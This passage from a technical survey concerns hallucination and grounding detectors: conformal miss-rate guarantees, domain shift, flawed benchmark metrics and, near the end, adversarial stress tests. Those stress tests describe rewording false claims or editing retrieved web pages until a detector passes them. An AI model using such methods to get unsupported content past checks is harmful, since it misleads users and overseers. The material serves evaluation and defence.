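| Summaries | 0.377 | 71% | 85% | 34% | 0.011 |
| Question answering | 0.395 | 98% | 97% | 2% | 0.005 |
| Dialogue | 0.421 | 71% | 78% | 32% | 0.013 |

Goswami and Kurra describe their estimates as unbiased, but they use the same predictions to fit the calibration curve, choose the threshold and report the results. With thousands of examples, this reuse probably changes F1 very little, but it makes the low ECE much less informative.

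The precision floor also depends on the share of answers that are ungrounded, which is about half in the benchmark. If that share were 5% and the error rates stayed the same, precision on summaries would be 12%.

The system can also decline to judge uncertain cases. Leaving out about a tenth of the summaries raised precision from 71% to 80%, but the published F1 implies that recall fell from 85% to 77%. On dialogue, recall fell from 78% to 67%. Abstaining therefore suits a user who wants fewer false alarms, but not one who is mainly worried about misses.

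The near-perfect result on question answering is similar to the fine-tuned Mistral detector's result on the same benchmark. Both results may be due more to the style of HaluEval's wrong answers than to good checking.

### Limiting the miss rate without probabilities

Split conformal calibration can limit the miss rate even if the scores are not probabilities. It needs n ungrounded outputs that played no part in training:

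1. Score the n outputs and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose a whole number k and use the k-th lowest score as the threshold t.
3. Flag a new output if its score is at least t.

The detector then misses a new ungrounded output with probability at most k/(n + 1). The proof assumes only that the n + 1 ungrounded outputs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from the same population satisfy this.

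We rank the new score together with the n calibration scores, from lowest to highest. The detector misses the new output only if its score is below t, in which case at most k − 1 calibration scores are lower and its rank is k or less. By exchangeability, the new output is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so its rank is k or less with probability k/(n + 1). Ties can only make a miss less likely, because the detector flags an output that scores exactly t.

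To keep the miss rate at or below a target α, k must be the largest whole number that does not exceed α(n + 1). With 595 calibration outputs and a target of 5%, α(n + 1) is 29.8, so k is 29. The 29th lowest score gives a limit of 29/596, or 4.87%, while the 30th would exceed the target at 30/596, or 5.03%.

*The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025), a single-author preprint, rounds up to 30. This is an easy mistake because conformal methods usually take a threshold from the upper end of the scores, where rounding up is safe. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) does this in a similar proof for a related method. The difference hardly matters with 595 outputs, but with 30, rounding up raises the limit from 3.2% to 6.5%. With fewer than 19 outputs, using a calibration score as the threshold cannot guarantee 5%, and the only safe threshold is one that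 flags everything.

### "The Semantic Illusion"

The proof makes no assumption about the quality of the score, and it places no limit on false alarms. Sinha shows how many there can be. The detector averages three suspicion scores, which come from embedding similarity, an entailment model and the similarity of individual words. Sinha calibrated it to detect 95% of ungrounded outputs on each of four datasets:

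| Dataset | Origin of the errors | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT, asked for wrong answers | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Several models doing their task | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 writing biographies | 96.5% | 50% |

Detection is close to the target everywhere, but on HaluEval the detector reaches it by flagging nearly every answer. Flagging 95% of answers at random would catch 95% of the errors and flag 95% of the grounded answers, so the detector does worse than chance on HaluEval. It also does worse than chance at a lower target, where it caught 80.6% of the errors and flagged 90.2% of the grounded answers.

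The smaller datasets give less certain results. The RAGTruth rate comes from 65 grounded responses, with a 95% interval from 77.2% to 94.5%, so the score may be only slightly better than chance. About 92% of the WikiBio texts contain errors, so only about 19 are grounded.

Sinha contrasts these results with those of an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which had a false-alarm rate of 7% on HaluEval, and concludes that reasoning can solve the task. The abstract calls the judge GPT-4, and the appendix once gives its false-alarm rate as 11%. More importantly, the judge detected only 67% of the errors, far below the 95% target. It was still clearly better than the embeddings, which had a false-alarm rate of about 78% at the same detection rate.

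The judge gave only verdicts, so it had no threshold to lower. Reaching 95% detection using those verdicts alone would require flagging a random 85% of the answers it passed, which would raise the false-alarm rate from 7% to about 86%. A graded score, such as the probability of the word "hallucination", might do much better, but Sinha did not test one.

Sinha describes the HaluEval errors as real hallucinations, but TRIVIA+ classes them as prompted. This matters for Sinha's explanation that newer models, trained on human feedback, make more plausible errors than GPT-3 did. The plausibility of errors written on request is weak evidence of how plausible ChatGPT's unprompted errors are. The RAGTruth result is better evidence that embedding similarity fails on unprompted errors.

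Sinha's claim that only reasoning succeeds on HaluEval also conflicts with HALT-RAG's results. Sinha's imitation of HALT-RAG had a false alarm rate of 57% at a detection rate of 93%, while the original had a false alarm rate of 2% at a detection rate of 97% on HaluEval's questions. The original was trained on HaluEval's labels, which may explain the difference.

### Limits of the guarantee

The 5% limit holds on average over possible calibration sets, as *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out for split conformal methods in general. A single set can still produce a threshold that is too high. With 595 outputs and k = 29, the true miss rate usually lies between about 3.3% and 6.7%, and it has about a 42% chance of exceeding 5%. Lowering k to 23 reduces that chance to below 10% but causes more false alarms.

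The limit also applies only to the average miss rate across cases. If five sixths of the ungrounded outputs are news summaries with a miss rate of 2%, and the rest are clinical notes with a miss rate of 20%, the overall rate is 5%. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, criticise existing methods because a single threshold can protect hard prompts too little and easy ones too much. The simplest remedy is a separate threshold for each domain, which requires at least 19 ungrounded examples per domain for a 5% limit. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) develops such guarantees for groups that the user specifies in advance. These guarantees still hold if the mix of groups changes, but they don't cover new kinds of text.

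Labelling errors weaken the guarantee too. A calibration set contains only the ungrounded outputs that annotators recognised. If the ones they overlooked are subtler and get lower scores, the detector will miss more than 5% of all ungrounded outputs. The corrections to RAGTruth suggest that such oversights can be common.

The guaranteed 5% limit doesn't hold when an adversary selects the inputs, because they are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. Someone who can see the detector's verdicts can rewrite an ungrounded output until it passes, then submit only that version. If each rewrite had an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 50 would pass is 92%.

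### Removing claims and controlling other losses

Mohri and Hashimoto use conformal calibration to edit an answer rather than flag it. They split the answer into claims, score each claim for support, and remove those at or below a threshold. For each calibration answer, they find the lowest threshold that leaves only correct claims. Suppose an answer has a correct claim scored 0.9, a wrong one scored 0.7 and another correct one scored 0.6. The threshold is then 0.7, which removes both the wrong claim and the second correct one.

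With n calibration answers, sorting these thresholds and taking the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, guarantees that everything left in a new answer is correct with probability at least 1 − α. With GPT-4, this raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% on biographies, from 78% to 93% on Natural Questions and from 75% to 95% on mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims. GPT-4 answered without a source, so these figures measure correctness rather than grounding. The method defines correctness as support from a reference text, so the same guarantee applies to grounding when the source is used as the reference.

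An empty answer counts as correct, so a system can meet its target by deleting everything. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that when models were given a reference text, few true claims were kept at high targets, whichever scoring method was used. Small entailment models scored claims as well as language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

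They also tested answers containing more errors than the calibration data. When they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones, the share of filtered answers that were fully correct dropped well below the target. Putting enough false claims into the calibration set as well restored that share, but filtering then left many more answers empty.

Conformal risk control extends the miss limit to partial failures. Let L_i(t) be a loss between 0 and 1 for calibration output i, such as the share of its unsupported claims that get through at threshold t. This loss can only rise as the threshold rises. The method takes the highest t for which

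(L₁(t) + … + L_n(t) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

and the expected loss on a new exchangeable output is then at most α. If each loss is simply 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the k-th lowest score gives k − 1 misses in the calibration set, so the left side is k/(n + 1), the same limit as before.

A stronger guarantee limits the probability of choosing a bad threshold. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for models that describe images, requires the average calibration loss plus a safety margin to stay within the target. The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality and equals √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) for one fixed threshold, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. With n = 595 outputs and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.044, so a 5% target allows an average loss of only 0.6%, or three misses. The exact calculation for plain misses, which gave k = 23 above, allows 22. Hoeffding's margin is larger than necessary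 for yes-or-no losses, but it also covers fractional ones.

### When the data or the system changes

Calibration can stop being valid even when the inputs stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight small language models on multiple-choice questions, changing only a model's temperature or numerical precision after calibration. The guarantee was that a set of candidate answers would contain the right one 90% of the time. On the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with one fixed configuration in use, the actual rate was 90.2% when calibration had used the same configuration. When calibration had used a different one, the rate averaged 63.9% and was 50.8% in the worst case. In other settings, the effect was mild or the rate rose above the target.

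An LLM judge that uses token probabilities has the same weakness. Suppose it gives an ungrounded output a 0.30 probability of "Yes" at temperature 1, and the threshold is 0.25. At temperature 0.5, the log-odds double and the probability becomes 0.16, so the judge now passes an output it flagged at temperature 1.

A new prompt can also invalidate a threshold. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tests a threshold that decides which questions a model answers, with an error limit of 10%. Errors stayed at 7.8% with a more formal prompt but rose to 20.3% with one that asked for reasoning. Recalibrating on the reasoning prompt reduced errors to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues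 (2026) use conformal prediction to select retrieved passages for RAG. They acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't hold in general, because exchangeability depends on how the retriever works.

When the inputs change, one approach is to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from unlabelled prompts in the new domain, and derived the weights from its output. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, covering all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with 16 models. Without weights, several models fell short of the 90% coverage target on more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised median coverage for every model, with moderately larger answer sets. The theoretical guarantee has an error term that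 depends on how differently the scores behave in the new domain, and estimating that term would require labels from that domain. The experiments cover only multiple-choice questions.

In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) update such weights continuously as prompts arrive and use them to filter claims. They prove that the average error rate over time approaches the target as the number of prompts and calibration examples grows, but this doesn't limit the error rate in any particular week. The proof assumes that only the mix of prompts and responses changes, while the probability that a claim in a given response is correct stays the same.

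Another family of methods needs no assumption about the data. After each decision, the method adjusts its working error level α_t according to whether the decision was an error:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. An error makes the next threshold stricter. With α and γ both at 0.05, the error rate over 1,000 decisions is guaranteed to be within 2 percentage points of 5%, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) shows that this guarantee holds whatever weights the method gives to past examples. In the paper's experiments, weighting by similarity did not consistently improve on simpler methods. The method is difficult to apply to a grounding detector because the update needs the correct label after each decision, and nobody normally checks the outputs that pass.

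Limiting errors is also easier if the system may withhold any number of answers. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that must also answer a minimum share of questions in the new domain. It proves that no amount of data is enough to certify both the error limit and the minimum share in every case if all that is known about the change in inputs is a limit on how much more common any input can become. The paper's procedure adds assumptions about the change and issues no certificate when the evidence is insufficient. It issued none in the paper's test on real data, which moved from questions about Wikipedia articles (SQuAD) to questions about news (NewsQA).

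## What changes when the domain changes

Developers often fit a detector to one kind of material and then use it on another. They may apply a threshold that worked on news summaries to clinical notes, or a company may replace the model that writes the outputs. Changes like these can damage the detector's ranking, probabilities or threshold, and the remedy depends on which of them is affected.

### Four kinds of change

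The source texts can change in subject, length, format or language. In a finance example from the TRIVIA+ annotation guidelines, an answer gives a bank's share price for "today, August 08, 2024". The article reports the same price for "today", but its timestamp is 1 August, so the answer contradicts the source. A detector fitted to encyclopedia articles may not have been fitted to use timestamps, so it may rank such answers badly. Unfamiliar text can also raise or lower all scores, which makes the old threshold too strict or too lenient.

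The model that writes the outputs can change too. If a hospital replaces the model that summarises its records, the new one may make fewer but subtler errors. The detector's probabilities of error would then be too high, because they were calibrated to the old error rate. Because the errors are subtler, the detector would also miss a larger share of them and have more trouble ranking them above correct statements.

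Prevalence can change by itself. Suppose a company rewrites a confusing help page, and the share of ungrounded answers from its customer-support assistant falls from 20% to 4%, while the remaining errors are of the same kind. The detector's AUROC, miss rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, but with a miss rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, its precision drops from 67% to 25%. Its probabilities are too high until someone applies the correction for prevalence described earlier.

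Finally, the rule for what counts as supported can change. Suppose a lease requires 60 days' notice, and an answer says that a tenant leaving on 31 December must give notice by 1 November. One law firm may accept the calculation, while another may accept only dates stated in the lease. The detector gives the answer the same score at both firms, but the labels differ, so every measure of its performance can differ too. Unlabelled outputs can't reveal this change.

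| Change | Ranking | Probabilities | Error rates at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source texts | Can get worse | Can be too high or too low | Both can change |
| Generating model | Gets worse if errors are subtler | Wrong if it makes more or fewer errors | Mainly the miss rate |
| Prevalence alone | Same | Wrong, but a formula corrects them | Same, though precision changes |
| Rule for support | Can change with the labels | Can be too high or too low | Both can change |

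Several things usually change at once when the domain changes, including the share of answers that are ungrounded. In TRIVIA+, 14% of the answers about COVID-19 articles were ungrounded, compared with 50% of those about DROP's paragraphs. The rate also varied by model, from 18% for the commercial model to 43% for Mixtral. In Cherif's tests, which measured correctness, the share of wrong answers ranged from 2.5% to 93% across three sets of questions. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.05 where 2.5% are wrong and 0.96 where 93% are wrong, so a difference in F1 between domains may have little to do with the detector.

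### Longer sources

Chen and colleagues grouped their TRIVIA+ results by the length of the source in characters:

| | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers ungrounded | 40.0% | 36.6% | 27.8% |
| F1, LLM judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| F1, SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |
| F1, Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |

They conclude that all detectors degrade sharply on long sources. For the judge, the lower share of ungrounded answers could explain the whole drop in F1. Overall, the judge missed 18% of ungrounded answers and wrongly flagged 29% of grounded ones. If both rates stayed constant, reducing the share of ungrounded answers from 40.0% to 27.8% would lower F1 from about 0.73 to 0.64, which is as large as the observed drop. This assumes that the test set has the same shares of ungrounded answers as the full dataset.

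The same calculation explains only about 0.09 of the fine-tuned detector's 0.22 drop, so that detector does seem to have trouble with long sources. A likely reason is that Chen and colleagues left out the longest 16% of the training examples, roughly half of those with sources over 5,000 characters.

Length is a hard limit for ReDeEP. This detector runs a Llama model over the source and the answer, and uses the model's internal activity to measure how much it attends to the source and how far its predictions seem to draw on memorised knowledge. It combines the two into a suspicion score, which is high when the model attends little to the source and relies heavily on memorised knowledge. ReDeEP has to store the attention between every pair of tokens, so its memory use grows with the square of the text's length. On TRIVIA+, 14% of the responses were too long for the 7-billion-parameter version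 and 22% for the 13-billion one, even on a graphics card with 95 GB of memory. Chen and colleagues gave those responses a default score of 0.5.

The smaller version of ReDeEP fell from an F1 of 0.630 on RAGTruth to 0.535 on TRIVIA+, and the larger version fell from 0.612 to 0.531. Prevalence can't explain this drop, because about 35% of the responses are ungrounded in both test sets. Flagging every response would give an F1 of about 0.52 on either set, so ReDeEP is barely better than that on TRIVIA+.

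### Recognising the task instead of the error

ReDeEP's higher score on RAGTruth may never have reflected much ability to find errors. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, split the RAGTruth results by task, using responses by Llama 2 7B:

| Task | Share ungrounded | ReDeEP's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
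| Business descriptions | 86% | 0.395 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.636 |
| Summaries | 46% | 0.577 |
| All three together | | 0.732 |

The combined AUROC is higher than any of the three separate ones because the business descriptions contain errors so often. A detector can get a high combined AUROC by scoring descriptions above answers and summaries, without finding any particular error. A rule that flags all descriptions and only descriptions has an AUROC of 0.712. Descriptions are also easy to recognise, since only they come from structured records. A simple classifier on the model's hidden states identified them perfectly.

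TRIVIA+ contains only question answering, so this shortcut doesn't work there. In Chen and colleagues' test, the smaller version of ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.737 on all of RAGTruth and 0.593 on TRIVIA+. The drop is only about 0.04 when measured from the 0.636 for RAGTruth's questions, although the 0.636 covers just one model's responses. Much of the apparent failure to transfer may therefore be a weakness that ReDeEP already had on RAGTruth's questions.

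Dubanowska and colleagues also tested detectors on datasets other than the ones used to tune or train them. When they tuned ReDeEP's settings on RAGTruth and tested it on Dolly, another set of labelled answers, its AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level. With settings tuned on Dolly, it was 0.62. The loss was small when they tested ReDeEP on RAGTruth, where its AUROC was 0.75 with settings tuned on RAGTruth and 0.72 with settings tuned on Dolly. They also trained four kinds of classifier on a model's internal states using RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where the AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.55.

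They conclude that detectors cannot currently generalise to new data. That is fair for the detectors they tested, all of which use a model's internal states, but they did not test entailment models or LLM judges. Some probes also do well within a single task. The 14-billion-parameter observer probe described earlier had an AUROC of 0.838 on RAGTruth's summaries alone.

### What averages hide

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of detection metric on four datasets, with text from 37 language models. Only two of the datasets, BEGIN and HaluEval, have labels to compare the metrics with. BEGIN consists of dialogues that people annotated, and HaluEval contains errors that a model was prompted to make. The new text from the 37 models has no human labels, so it can show where the metrics disagree but not which one is right.

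Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, varied widely on the labelled data. Its weighted F1 (the average of the two classes' F1, weighted by class size) was 0.74 to 0.83 on the three parts of BEGIN, but 0.49 and 0.53 on the two parts of HaluEval, about the same as guessing. An LLM judge (GPT-4o mini, though the paper calls it GPT-4) varied less, from 0.66 to 0.84.

The "mirage" in the paper's subtitle comes from metrics that look good because they flag almost everything. On one part of BEGIN, where about 83% of the 2,950 responses were ungrounded, the consistency score from UniEval, a general evaluation model, flagged all but one response and still reached a weighted F1 of 0.75. On another part, where about 61% were ungrounded, nearly the same behaviour scored 0.47. Kulkarni and colleagues contributed to this by choosing the threshold with the highest weighted F1, which on such uneven data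 can be one that flags everything.

LLM-AggreFact reduces the problem by averaging balanced accuracy over its datasets, which cover news, dialogue, science and healthcare. But balanced accuracy can combine very different miss and false-alarm rates, and *MiniCheck* uses a threshold of 0.5 for all datasets unless stated otherwise. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) examined five detectors at that threshold on 14 datasets from the benchmark. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo had a miss rate of 47% and a false-alarm rate of 32%, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had nearly the reverse. For both detectors, the two rates differed by more than 20 percentage points on half of the datasets.

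These differences can distort estimates of how often a model makes errors. On summaries of media interviews, all five detectors had a balanced accuracy of 68% to 72%, but GPT-4 Turbo understated the share of unsupported claims by 12 points and one of the MiniCheck models overstated it by 11.

Godbole and Jia found that the detectors tended to pass unsupported claims that reused the source's wording and to flag supported claims that paraphrased it. This likely explains why the same threshold behaves so differently across domains. A threshold would therefore tend to produce more misses in a domain where outputs copy most of their text, such as contract summaries, and more false alarms where outputs explain technical text in plain language.

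Averages can also hide a failure at one type of reasoning. Ivry and Nahum (2025), in *Paladin-mini*, tested Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on their own benchmark and on eight LLM-AggreFact datasets, measuring balanced accuracy:

| Test | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | Paladin-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Eight LLM-AggreFact datasets, average | 77.7% | 73.1% |
| General | 84.0% | 92.0% |
| Logical | 92.8% | 97.1% |
| Time and dates | 90.0% | 82.0% |
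| Prices and arithmetic | 46.0% | 96.0% |

Bespoke-MiniCheck averages 78.2% over the four new categories, almost the same as on LLM-AggreFact, but it does worse than chance on arithmetic. In one example, a shop sells LEGO sets for $80 and toy cars for $120, with 15% off for three or more items. The detector flags the response's total of $238 for two sets and one car, although that total is correct.

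Ivry and Nahum also say that a high average can hide an inability to compare dates, but their results don't show that here, since Bespoke-MiniCheck beats Paladin-mini in that category. The arithmetic result also needs some caution because their company, Qualifire, developed both the benchmark and Paladin-mini, trained the model on synthetic errors in prices and dates, and doesn't say how many examples each category has. Bespoke-MiniCheck may also be following a different rule, as with the lease above. A detector that requires the source to state every figure will flag correct calculations, which are supported under the TRIVIA+ guidelines.

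### Law, medicine and peer review

Legal answers are difficult for grounding detectors because a small wording change can alter a rule. For *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o create ungrounded answers by subtly changing ones that legal professionals at Thomson Reuters had checked against the retrieved cases and statutes. In one original answer, a party must keep evidence until the case is over or until it no longer has good reason to expect one. The altered version replaces the second condition with the filing of a motion to dismiss.

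On 316 test answers, two versions of Vectara's detector had macro-F1 scores of 0.59 and 0.56, only slightly better than guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.755 when asked directly. The best method, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to extract claims from the source and the answer and then compare them, scored 0.774. It classified about four more answers correctly than GPT-4o but took 26 seconds per answer instead of about two. The 0.8 reported in the abstract is from the development set.

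Training on legal examples helped little. A classifier fine-tuned on 558 sentence pairs from the same data reached 0.615. The experiment has no matching test outside law, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from legal language and how much from the subtlety of the edits. GPT-4o also judged errors it had written, which may have affected its score.

*Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Chundru and Biswas, 2026) reports that a detector trained on HaluEval had an F1 of 0.915 on HaluEval but 0.52 on SciFact's biomedical claims. If at least 35% of the SciFact claims were ungrounded, flagging every claim would have done as well. Chundru and Biswas see this as a reason to train on data from the target domain. But SciFact differs from HaluEval in more than subject, and the detector may have relied partly on the style of HaluEval's errors, which were produced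 by prompting a model. Chundru and Biswas argue against this explanation because F1 on summaries fell by 24% when they removed the source. That result shows that the detector used the source for summaries, but the style of the errors could still matter, especially in question answering.

Training on prompted errors can work when the new material is similar. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark paper on errors in scientific peer reviews, trained detectors on ICLR reviews with planted errors and tested them on 1,161 real reviews from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference. Annotators had found 20 errors in the NeurIPS reviews. The best detector caught all 20, although with so few errors its true miss rate could be as high as 17%. Its false-alarm rate was 22.1%. If that rate applies to whole reviews, the detector raised about 250 false alarms while finding the 20 real errors.

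### When another model writes the text

Changing the generating model has usually hurt detectors less than changing the source texts. *HalluPeer* trained detectors on errors planted by Qwen3-32B and tested them on errors planted by Mistral Small 3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. F1 on the first of its three tasks changed by 0.01 to 0.02 on average. But all three models followed the same procedure for planting errors, which probably made the errors more alike than those the models would make unprompted.

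Other detectors gave similar results on unprompted text. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), when probes trained on one model's text were tested on other models' text, their AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its usual value. Those probes are meant to detect false statements, whether or not a source supports them. The observer probes described earlier also lost little performance on text from models that were not in their training data.

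ReDeEP is more sensitive to which model wrote the response, at least in its larger version. Its AUROC was 0.798 when the 13-billion-parameter Llama model checked its own RAGTruth responses, and 0.727 on the responses of all six models. For the smaller version, the difference was only 0.01. Chen and colleagues suggest that the larger model's use of memorised knowledge is less informative about text that another model wrote.

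A larger change, such as replacing a 2023 language model with a 2026 one whose errors are rarer and possibly subtler, could reduce a detector's reliability more.

### Leaving one domain out

A leave-one-domain-out test estimates how a detector will do in a domain for which it has no labels. Suppose a developer has labelled data from news, customer support, medicine, law and finance. With law held out, the test runs as follows:

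1. Train the detector on examples from the other four domains.
2. Fit the probability curve on separate examples from those four.
3. Choose the threshold on further examples from the same four.
4. Run the finished detector on the legal examples without adjusting anything, and measure AUROC, calibration, miss rate and false-alarm rate.

The developer then repeats the procedure, holding out each of the other domains in turn. A prompted judge needs no training, but the developer must still write its prompt, choose any examples in it and set its threshold using only the domains that are not held out.

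The measurements show what kind of repair is needed. If AUROC stays about the same but the false-alarm rate doubles, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC drops sharply, no threshold will restore the old performance, and the detector needs different training or a stronger model. To measure the value of labels from the new domain, the developer can do a second run, refitting the probabilities and the threshold on, say, 100 legal examples and testing on the rest.

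No earlier decision must depend on data from the held-out domain. Dubanowska and colleagues apply this rule even to detectors that have no training step, because the detectors' settings can still depend on the dataset, as ReDeEP's did. The held-out domain also shouldn't share passages with the training data, as might be the case with TRIVIA+ and RAGTruth.

*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) sets a harder task for detectors of untruthful answers, training them on a single domain and testing them on several others. Leave-one-domain-out testing is closer to ordinary practice, where developers use all the data they have. But with five domains it gives only five results, which are weak evidence of how badly the detector might do in a sixth. The worst result is therefore worth reporting alongside the average.

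### One threshold or one per domain

A single threshold can fail across domains even when the ranking within each domain is unaffected. In an invented example, scores in support chats are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with a mean of 0 for grounded outputs and 2 for ungrounded ones. In contracts, unfamiliar wording raises every score by 1. AUROC is 0.92 in both domains.

| Threshold | Misses, chats | False alarms, chats | Misses, contracts | False alarms, contracts |
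|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | 16% | 16% | 2% | 50% |
| 1.5 for both | 31% | 7% | 7% | 31% |
| 1 for chats, 2 for contracts | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

With equal amounts of both kinds of text, the miss rate and false-alarm rate average 19% at the compromise threshold of 1.5, compared with 16% with separate thresholds. The overall increase is small, but the detector now misses nearly a third of the errors in chats.

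Setting a separate threshold for each domain takes more labels, mainly because ungrounded outputs are rare. The conformal method described earlier needs at least 19 ungrounded outputs to limit the miss rate to 5%. If 5% of outputs are ungrounded, finding 19 takes about 380 labels on randomly chosen outputs. That is enough for one global threshold, but separate thresholds for ten domains need about 3,800 labels. Measuring a miss rate of about 16% to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 50 ungrounded outputs, or 1,000 labels per domain.

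Measuring the false-alarm rate takes far fewer labeled outputs than measuring the miss rate. A random sample of 100 outputs at 5% prevalence contains about 95 grounded ones, enough to measure a 16% false-alarm rate to within about 7 points. Such a sample would reveal the 50% rate in the contracts example. The developer could then raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate returns to 16%. In the example, this also restores the miss rate, but only because the scores of grounded and ungrounded outputs rose by the same amount. If only the grounded scores had risen, the new threshold of 2 would miss half of the ungrounded outputs.

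Labels from the new domain are therefore still needed to check for misses. Godbole and Jia found that choosing a threshold on labelled data consistently reduced the errors in estimated hallucination rates, and they advise users to check a detector against human judgments in each new domain. A system with a separate threshold for each domain must also identify which domain an output belongs to, which is not always clear. For example, a support assistant's answer about a contract clause could fall under either the customer support threshold or the contract threshold.

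## Adversarial claims, how they are built and what they reveal

A stress test deliberately makes a detector's inputs harder, which a new domain does only by accident. An attacker edits claims to make the detector decide wrongly and counts how often it does. Two stress tests of the same detector can give very different failure rates, depending on what the attacker is allowed to do and whether the edited claims are labeled correctly.

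### What a stress test has to specify

An attacker may change the claim, the source or the question. Rewording a false claim can help it get past a detector. An attacker can change the source if, for example, they can edit a web page that the system will retrieve. Changing the question usually targets the model that writes the answer. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) searched for rewordings of the question that kept its meaning, and they report that these made GPT-5-mini's answers up to 50% less faithful to the source. This is a failure of the generating model, and a good detector might still have caught every bad answer.

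Evaluators also have to state which error the attacker wants. Someone trying to publish an invented figure wants the detector to miss it, while someone trying to get a rival's sound answers blocked wants the detector to flag them. A single failure rate for both attacks would not show when a detector resists one but not the other.

Adversarial tests also differ in how much the attacker knows about the detector. In a white-box test, the attacker has the detector's weights and can calculate which words affect its score most. In a black-box test, the attacker sees only the detector's outputs, or nothing at all. Grey-box tests fall in between.

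The number of tries matters too, because an attacker who can keep rewriting a claim until it passes needs only one success.

Finally, a test can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed test gives every detector the same edited claims, so their results are easy to compare. In an adaptive test, the attacker uses the detector's responses to choose the next edit. A detector can learn to handle the edits in a fixed test and still fail against an attacker who tries different ones.

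*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states most of these terms. Its attacker sees the source, rewrites only the claim, and tries to get a refuted claim past the detector in one attempt, without feedback. The resulting failure rate therefore measures a weak attack, and a persistent attacker could do better.

### Edits that keep the label and edits that flip it

A label-preserving edit changes the wording of a claim but leaves its correct label as it was. A label-flipping edit reverses the label. Suppose the source says that a museum moved to Dock Street in 2004:

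| Original claim | Edit | Edited claim | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved in 2004 (grounded) | Preserving | It was in 2004 that it moved | False alarm |
| Moved in 2004 (grounded) | Flipping | Did not move in 2004 | Miss |
| Moved in 2014 (ungrounded) | Preserving | It was in 2014 that it moved | Miss |
| Moved in 2014 (ungrounded) | Flipping | Did not move in 2014 | False alarm |

A test needs both edits that preserve a claim's correct label and edits that flip it. A detector that always repeats its first verdict keeps its original accuracy on the label-preserving edits, but it gets a flipped claim wrong whenever it judged the original correctly. A detector that reverses its verdict whenever the wording changes keeps its accuracy on the flipped claims and fails on label-preserving edits of the claims it first judged correctly.

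Adding "not" to a grounded claim always makes it ungrounded, but adding "not" to an ungrounded claim makes it grounded only if the source contradicts the original claim. If the source doesn't mention a café, "the museum has a café" and "the museum has no café" are both ungrounded.

Average accuracy can also hide the effect of an edit. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) tested two open models, Gemma 27B and Qwen 4B, on logic questions edited without changing the correct answers. Many of the models' answers changed, but overall accuracy hardly did because new errors roughly balanced new correct answers. A stress test should therefore compare the verdicts on each claim before and after the edit.

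Earlier datasets made these changes in different ways. For FEVER 2.0, a shared task in 2019, competing teams built adversarial claims about Wikipedia articles, and the organisers refined them by hand. VitaminC (2021) keeps the claim fixed and pairs it with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, from before and after a real factual revision, so that one supports the claim and the other doesn't. For BUMP (2023), people inserted a single error into each news summary, which gives pairs of summaries that differ only in that error.

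### AdvERSEM edits the meaning of a claim

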